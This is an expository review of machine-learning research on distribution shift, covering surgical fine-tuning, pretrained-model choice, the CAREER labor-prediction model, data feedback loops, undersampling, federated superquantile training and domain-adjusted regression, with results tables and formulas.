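The theory concerns two-layer networks. If a corruption multiplies each input by an invertible matrix A, the first layer can undo it by applying A⁻¹ before its old weights. If every target label is t times the old one, the last layer can match the new labels by multiplying its weights by t, but the first layer may be unable to match them. For example, if the hidden units can't be negative and the last layer's weights are all positive, no change to the first layer can make the output negative, as a negative t would require.

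Lee and colleagues also proved that in some cases first-layer tuning reaches zero target error from a small sample while full fine-tuning never does. Full fine-tuning changes the last layer to fit the sample, so that layer no longer matches features absent from the sample. The mechanism is much the same as in the one-feature model. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are.

Freezing layers mattered even more without labels. Lee and colleagues continually updated a model on corrupted ImageNet images, using an existing method that favors predictions that are confident and consistent across altered copies of an image. Updating every layer reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

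Trying every block takes several training runs. The paper also tests a shortcut, which gives each part of the network a learning rate based on the size of its gradient relative to its weights. The shortcut matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the table, but did worse than fine-tuning the best block on six of them.

Later results weaken the case for surgical fine-tuning as a general rule. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) covers networks that approximate physical simulations. Updating only the normalization and output layers, which make up 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training from scratch, and full fine-tuning did best.

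*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tests all 35 ways to choose three of seven groups of layers when repairing one image classifier's errors, with no distribution shift involved. A choice that had earlier removed a net 22 errors removed only 9 in the new run, so much of the apparent benefit of a clever choice may be noise. Lee and colleagues, however, compared every single block over three runs, which makes their larger gains more credible than their smaller ones.

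The idea is still used, for example in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) to choose which parts of a robot-control model to adapt. The name is now used more loosely. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) uses "surgical" for ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, which adds small trainable matrices and does not depend on finding the right layers.

### Which pretrained model, and for which shift?

The choice of starting model can matter more than the choice of training method. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 1,330 models fine-tuned from seven pretrained ones. They concluded that ERM with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, competes strongly with specialized methods if the pretrained model suits the data. On satellite images, average worst-region accuracy ranged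 from 36.6% to 37.7% across five training methods. With ERM and standard augmentation, it ranged from 34.5% to 39.1% across the pretrained models.

No pretrained model was best on every dataset. MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of images, had the best average results on satellite images and tissue slides, where no single object dominates. It did worst of all the models on wildlife photographs, where it scored 28.4 with ERM and standard augmentation, against 40.9 for a network that had learned from 14 million labeled images.

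Augmentation also had large effects. With the benchmark's default model, standard augmentation raised accuracy on slides from an unseen hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%, and Liu and colleagues raised it to 91.8% by blending pairs of images and their labels. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) had already found across more than 85,000 models that pretraining and augmentation often help a lot, but that the best method varies with the dataset and the shift.

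Liu and colleagues' good scores on Waterbirds are not evidence that pretraining alone removes bias, because their "ordinary" training already used group labels to counter the misleading cue. It drew equally from all four combinations of bird and background.

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argued that pretraining helps with some distribution shifts but not others. They proved that in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the starting weights affect the model's behavior only on inputs that vary in ways the fine-tuning data don't. Pretraining can therefore help a model fine-tuned on daytime photographs handle photographs taken at night, but it can't correct a model that has learned from its fine-tuning data that cats are usually indoors.

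Experiments with deep networks largely fit this rule. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pretrained models under distribution shift and compared their accuracy with what models trained from scratch with the same ImageNet accuracy would predict. Some pretrained models did much better than predicted on sketches, but on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs much like the originals, the largest advantage was 1.8 points.

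They also addressed bias in the CelebA hair-color task by editing photographs so that each person appeared both blond and not blond. Fine-tuning on 64 of these images gave a more robust model than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, even though the 64 images showed only women. Pretraining helped the model generalize to men.

Pretraining only partly prepares models for unfamiliar inputs. In *LAION-C* (2025), vision models trained on web-scale data kept high accuracy on an older test of corrupted images but did much worse on newly designed distortions. One plausible reason is that web images already contain plenty of blur and compression. Fine-tuning one model on the exact new distortions raised its accuracy substantially, so the images still held enough information to classify them.

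### CAREER: from résumés to surveys

Vafa, Palikot and colleagues (2022) applied pretraining to labor economics in *CAREER*. Economists predict people's next jobs from surveys that represent the population well but cover only thousands of workers. Résumés are plentiful, but they over-represent college graduates, under-represent manual laborers, and lack wages and demographic details. The team pretrained a model on 23.7 million résumés, then fine-tuned the whole model on three US surveys of 9,000 to 12,000 people each.

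CAREER is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, but it processes a sequence of yearly jobs instead of words. It turns a person's job history, education, location and the year into a list of numbers. It uses these numbers to predict first whether the person will change jobs and, if so, which occupation comes next. Predicting in two steps is useful because people often stay in the same job from year to year, whereas the same word seldom appears twice in a row.

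The metric is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely jobs.

| Survey | Standard regression | CAREER without pretraining | CAREER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | 18.97 | 14.79 | 13.88 |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, 1979 | 15.03 | 12.00 | 11.32 |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, 1997 | 20.81 | 15.22 | 14.15 |

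Much of the gain over the regression comes from the better model, and pretraining adds a further 6% to 7%. On the 1979 survey, pretraining did not help with fewer than 20,000 résumés. On the 1997 survey, CAREER had a perplexity of 30.2 when forecasting six years ahead without training data from after 2014, compared with 36.3 for the best alternative. Adding CAREER's summary of each job history to a standard wage regression reduced the squared error for 2009 from 0.204 to 0.183.

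These averages do not show whether predictions improved for manual laborers, whom the résumés under-represent. Vafa and colleagues warned that bias from the résumés could survive fine-tuning and advised economists to check accuracy within demographic groups.

The CAREER paper's title has changed as the field has. The NeurIPS programme lists the spotlight talk as "Economic Prediction of Labor Sequence Data Under Distribution Shift". A later version has "Transfer Learning" in its title, and another has "A Foundation Model for Labor Sequence Data".

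### Data feedback loops

A model can also cause a shift in its own future training data. The spotlight paper *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considered an image tagger whose users post its tags online, where developers later collect them to train the next version. If two thirds of the women in ambiguous hospital photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, the tagger makes the fewest errors by labeling them all as nurses, but those labels make the next training set more biased. A tagger that labels a random two thirds as nurses makes more errors but leaves the proportions unchanged.

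In each round of their model, people label m new examples and the latest model labels k. Let δ be the most bias that a model adds to whatever is in its training data. If the bias of the training data settles at b above the human level, the model's labels have bias b + δ. The new examples must then average out to b:

k(b + δ)/(m + k) = b

This gives b = kδ/m, so the model's own bias is b + δ = δ(m + k)/m. Taori and Hashimoto proved that this is an upper limit after any number of rounds, provided that δ does not grow with the dataset. The limit is 2δ if models label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label 80%, and there is no limit if humans label none of them.

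In an image-classification test where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds in which a model supplied 80% of the labels. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the dataset kept growing, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

The results were much worse for a model that labels people and activities in photographs. In the categories that Taori and Hashimoto tracked, such as cooking, about 70% of the people were women, but the first model labeled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. In categories where most people were men, the share labeled as men also rose.

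For text, the outcome depended on the method used to generate it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds. With random sampling from the likely words, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The beam-search result exceeded the predicted limit, which Taori and Hashimoto had calculated from the first model's measured bias, a measurement that can underestimate δ.

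Training each model five times as long reduced the final beam-search figure to 0.8, because the model nearly memorized its data and behaved more like a sampler. This improved stability but raised perplexity on new text from 32 to 599.

Later research on model-generated data suggests that human data plays the same role there. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that rare cases disappear when successive models learn mainly from their predecessors' output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that errors stay bounded if developers keep the original human data and add the generated data to it. Taori and Hashimoto's model also keeps all earlier data and adds new human labels in every round.

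## Accepted papers on subgroups and unseen domains

If one group makes up only a tenth of the training data, a team can keep a model from performing poorly on it by discarding most of the data from other groups. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) proved in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* that in some settings no method can do much better.

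### Discarding majority data

Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 900 healthy patients and 100 with pneumonia, and wants a model that works well for both groups. Undersampling means training the model on all 100 pneumonia cases and a random 100 of the healthy ones.

Chatterji and colleagues analyzed a method that divides the range of a single feature, a number between 0 and 1, into bins and predicts the more common label in each. Suppose one bin covers 10% of healthy patients and 40% of those with pneumonia. In the full data it holds 90 healthy patients and 40 sick ones, so the method predicts "healthy". After undersampling, the bin holds about 10 healthy patients and 40 sick ones, so the method predicts "pneumonia", which is the better answer if new patients come equally from both groups.

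Giving each healthy patient a weight of one ninth would correct the bias without discarding anyone. But the extra 800 healthy patients only improve the estimate of how common each feature value is among healthy people. The model has to compare that with how common the same value is among people with pneumonia, and it still has data on only 100 patients with pneumonia.

Excess error is the error above that of the best possible classifier. Chatterji and colleagues proved that, with n minority examples, every method has a worst-case excess error of at least 1/(600 n^(1/3)), and that undersampling with bins achieves a constant times 1/n^(1/3). If pneumonia cases are the minority, having eight times as many would halve both bounds, but adding healthy patients would not change them. For n = 100 the lower bound is only 0.04 percentage points, so the result shows how the error shrinks as n grows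 but not how large it is. The result assumes that the frequency of feature values changes gradually within each label, and that the method has no other information about the shift.

The result is different if the groups are two hospitals where the same X-ray has the same chance of meaning pneumonia. Records from the larger hospital then help to the extent that its patients resemble those of the smaller one. With an overlap τ between 0 (no inputs in common) and 1 (identical distributions), the lower bound becomes

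1 / (200 [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

With 900 patients in one group and 100 in the other, the quantity in square brackets is 200 with no overlap, 280 at τ = 0.1 and 600 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.5 the lower bound is 31% below its value without overlap, so a method that uses all the data might beat undersampling.

The paper also compares published accuracies, in percent. The CIFAR scores are for balanced test sets and the others are for the worst group:

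| Dataset | Best other method | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 59.5 | 53.1 |
| CelebA | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| CivilComments | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 78.0 | 68.9 |

Undersampling did well on CelebA even though it discarded 97% of the training data. The nine-point loss on MultiNLI is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case, since real data may have structure that a better method can use. In a separate test with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, adding dog photographs raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding cat photographs brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.

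### Why a perfect fit can rule out invariance

Another approach keeps all the data and requires the model to ignore whatever differs between groups. A team might require, for instance, that patients with pneumonia get the same average score at both hospitals, and add a penalty to the training loss when they don't. With large models such penalties often have no effect. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, offered an explanation based on a simple model of the data:

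x = y(c + θs) + noise

The label y is +1 or −1. The core signal c is the same at every hospital, but the strength θ of the misleading signal s varies. Suppose θ is 1 at hospital A and 0.5 at hospital B, but could be −1 at a new hospital. A robust linear classifier has to use c and ignore s.

If the inputs have far more dimensions than there are patients, each training X-ray has its own noise pattern, nearly unrelated to the others. The part of the classifier that matters is a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier can fit a patient's X-ray by a clear margin only if the sum gives that X-ray enough weight, and every X-ray from hospital A adds some of s to the sum.

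With 900 patients from A and 100 from B, all weighted equally, the sum contains c + 0.95s, where 0.95 = (900 × 1 + 100 × 0.5)/1,000. If the squared length of s is twice that of c, the evidence for the correct label at a new hospital is proportional to 1 + 1.9θ. At θ = −1 this is −0.9, so the classifier is wrong more often than right.

Wald and colleagues proved that unequal weights don't solve the problem. For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, there is at least a 99% probability that any method that fits all the training data with a margin has an error of 50% or more at some value of θ. This result is broader than the one on reweighting from Ravikumar's group, which covered particular training procedures. Perfectly fitting classifiers that ignore s exist in this setting, but the data don't contain enough information to tell them from the others.

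Their remedy has two stages. They first split each hospital's data in half and train one classifier per hospital on the first halves. They then combine the two classifiers, using the other halves to choose weights that give sick patients the same average score at both hospitals. In the example, A's classifier contains c + s and B's contains c + 0.5s, so subtracting half of A's from B's removes s and leaves 0.5c. The second stage chooses only two weights, so it can't memorize individual patients.

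In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, five existing methods for invariance or group robustness beat ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. As the dimensions increased, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-stage method stayed robust. On Waterbirds, the researchers measured the gap between how often a linear model missed the target class on land backgrounds and on water backgrounds. With 1,000 or more features, a penalty did not narrow this gap in an ordinary model, but it did so by an average of 20% in the two-stage version.

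The workshop title described interpolation (a perfect fit) and invariance as "Fundamentally at Odds". The later title uses "Can Provably Preclude", which is closer to what the paper proves, because the theorem covers only linear models and particular combinations of signal strength and sample size.

### Federated learning for the worst-served clients

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model while their data stay on the devices. Each device, or client, has its own distribution, so the groups are already known. The usual objective is the average loss over clients, which can hide poor results for people with unusual handwriting or speech. The spotlight paper on superquantile aggregation replaced this average with the CVaR of the clients' losses, for example the average loss over the worst half of clients. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data*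 (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in full.

Treating clients as the units avoids the problem that CVaR has with individual right-or-wrong predictions. A client's error rate can take many values between 0 and 1, so the CVaR over clients depends on which clients the errors affect. The objective also bounds the expected loss for a new client whose data are a mixture of the training clients' data, if no training client has more than twice its ordinary share in that mixture. The expected loss is then at most the average for the worst half of the training clients.

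One round of training for the worst half works as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to a random sample of clients, usually 100.
2. Each client measures the model's loss on its own data, and together they estimate the median. Added noise and encryption keep individual losses private.
3. The clients train the model locally for several steps.
4. The server averages the updated models from clients whose loss was at or above the median, and gives the others no weight.

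Pillutla and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters from 1,730 writers and on the sentiment of tweets from 877 users. The table lists error rates in percent for their neural networks. A tenth of clients have an error rate above the 90th percentile.

| Training objective | Handwriting, 90th percentile | Handwriting, mean | Tweets, 90th percentile | Tweets, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
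| Average over all clients | 28.5 | 16.6 | 49.7 | 30.2 |
| Worst 80% | 26.2 | 16.1 | 46.5 | 30.3 |
| Worst 50% | 23.7 | 15.5 | 50.5 | 33.6 |
| Worst 10% | 25.5 | 16.4 | 86.5 | 52.0 |
| Approximately the single worst client | 45.1 | 33.0 | 57.8 | 37.7 |

On the handwriting data, focusing on the worst half of clients helped those that were badly served without raising the average error, and clients with little data gained most. The tweet results are much less convincing. Focusing on the worst 80% gave an improvement smaller than the variation between runs, and focusing on the worst 10% made training unstable because only about five clients contributed to each round. Mulumudi and colleagues' bound for small tails suggests the same difficulty.

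The advantage on handwriting also disappeared when each client fine-tuned the finished model on its own labeled data. The 90th-percentile error was then 8.7% whether the original training had used all clients or the worst 80%. Superquantile training therefore seems most useful for clients that can't supply their own labels.

### Adjusting each domain before the last layer

A client or hospital that supplied no training data is a harder problem, because there may be no similar group to weight more heavily. *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, a spotlight by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), used a deliberately unfair experiment to challenge the common explanation that models fail on unseen domains because ERM learns the wrong features.

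They fine-tuned a network by ERM on several domains, froze its features and retrained only the last layer, this time including labeled data from the test domain. They called this cheating, although they still measured accuracy on separate examples. The retrained network scored about 10 to 15 points above the best existing methods, and usually came close to a network trained in full on all the domains. Retraining the last layer in the same way on features from before fine-tuning did not work well. So ERM on the training domains had produced features useful in the new domain, and the main obstacle was finding the right last layer without labels from that domain.

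The DARE method assumes that each domain distorts a shared set of underlying features in its own way. It transforms the features within each domain so that they are uncorrelated and have the same spread. If a feature averages 0 at two hospitals but has a standard deviation of 2 at the first and 10 at the second, a value of 4 at the first and a value of 20 at the second both become 2. A model can then use the same last layer for both hospitals.

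The right adjustment for a new hospital is unknown. For the spread, DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. For the mean, it requires the last layer to give every class the same probability when the input is a training domain's average. If the domains differ in average brightness, for example, the last layer has to ignore brightness, even if it is somewhat informative.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that under their model this gives the smallest possible worst-case error over a restricted set of new domains. These domains can differ by any amount in directions where the training averages varied, but only by a bounded amount in new directions. They also assumed that the relation between the underlying features and the label stays the same, and that the distortions are linear with a common structure. If there are enough domains to reveal every direction in which the averages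 vary, DARE finds the best predictor exactly. With fewer, the bound on its gap from the best predictor can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of domains.

The accuracies below are percentages averaged over each benchmark's domains, with each domain held out in turn. All three methods fit only a last layer to the same frozen features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches for a predictor that is optimal in every training domain at once.

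| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 66.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 40.1 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

These gains are far smaller than those from cheating, so most of the problem remains unsolved. DARE scored 62.5% on one of the VLCS collections, below ERM's 66.1%. The results do support fitting the last layer separately, because several older methods that had done badly when training whole networks now often beat ERM. But the experiments on surgical fine-tuning showed that the last layer isn't always the right part to change.

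It is also doubtful whether such benchmarks still test unseen domains. They leave one style out of fine-tuning, but the billions of web images used to pretrain some models probably include many sketches and cartoons. Such a model may score highly on PACS because its pretraining data included the held-out style. The *LAION-C* results raise a similar doubt about older tests of corrupted images. Images from a new hospital or wildlife camera are probably a better test, if they are not in the pretraining data.

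### New combinations of familiar features

Every feature value in a new domain may be familiar even if the combinations are new. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, studied when a model can handle this. Their spotlight covers models of the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each fᵢ can be any function of its own feature or subset of features, and the model adds the results. The distribution of each feature alone must stay roughly the same in the new domain, but the way features occur together may change a lot.

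Suppose a risk score depends on whether a patient is young or old and whether the clinic is urban or rural. In the training data, young urban patients score 1, old urban patients score 3 and young rural patients score 2. Being old adds 2 and being rural adds 1, so an additive model predicts 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for old rural patients, who are not in the training data. If age has a larger effect at rural clinics, the prediction is wrong.

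The guarantee requires the covariance matrix of the features to be well-conditioned, meaning roughly that no feature is nearly a combination of the others. If all the old patients in training were rural and all the young ones urban, nobody could separate the effects of age and place. For two features with two values each, the squared error in the new domain is at most 2/(1 − |r|) times the training error, where r is their correlation in training. With equal numbers in the three training groups above, r is −0.5 and the factor is 4, while at a correlation of 0.99 the factor is 200.

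Dong and Ma called their assumptions "stylized" and noted that even two-layer networks have no such guarantee without further assumptions about the shift. *Engression* (2023) still describes the theory of extrapolation for nonlinear models as "quite limited". Additive effects have also been a useful starting point in biology. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) considers how to use experiments that switch off one gene at a time to predict the effect of switching off two at once. It aims to predict the whole distribution of outcomes across cells, while many methods predict only the average.

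*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) allows for some interactions between attributes. If only single attributes and pairs have effects, a team can predict what happens with three attributes, but it needs data on every single attribute, every pair, and the case with no attributes. On a logarithmic scale, and up to a normalizing constant, the value for ABC is AB + AC + BC − A − B − C plus the value with no attributes.

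Kang Du and Yu Xiang's spotlight in the NeurIPS programme, *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, dealt with changes in how the label arises. Many invariance methods, including DARE, assume that the label depends on its causes in the same way everywhere. That assumption fails if one hospital diagnoses pneumonia from a fainter shadow than another, because the same X-ray then gets different labels. A method must then look for a stable relation elsewhere in the data. Pillutla and colleagues noted the same limit in federated learning, where a single model can't serve two clients who label the same input differently.

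### Using knowledge of the application

DARE and the two-stage method infer what to ignore from differences between the training domains. *Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, a poster by Irena Gao, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang, relied on knowledge of the application instead. A targeted augmentation alters only features that vary between domains and are not useful for the prediction.

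On tissue slides, for instance, stain color varies between laboratories for reasons unrelated to cancer, so a team can train on copies with randomly altered colors. In wildlife photographs, backgrounds vary between cameras, but they also show the habitat, which helps identify the species. Pasting animals onto random backgrounds would remove this clue, so a team can instead use only backgrounds from places where the species lives.

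Two papers give good reason to expect more from this approach than from another general-purpose penalty. Chatterji and colleagues concluded from their lower bounds that beating undersampling requires methods suited to the particular shift. Wald and colleagues noted that augmentations that build in a known invariance already work in large models, and excluded these from their negative result. However, someone has to work out which differences are irrelevant in each application, and a mistake can teach the model to ignore a feature it needs.
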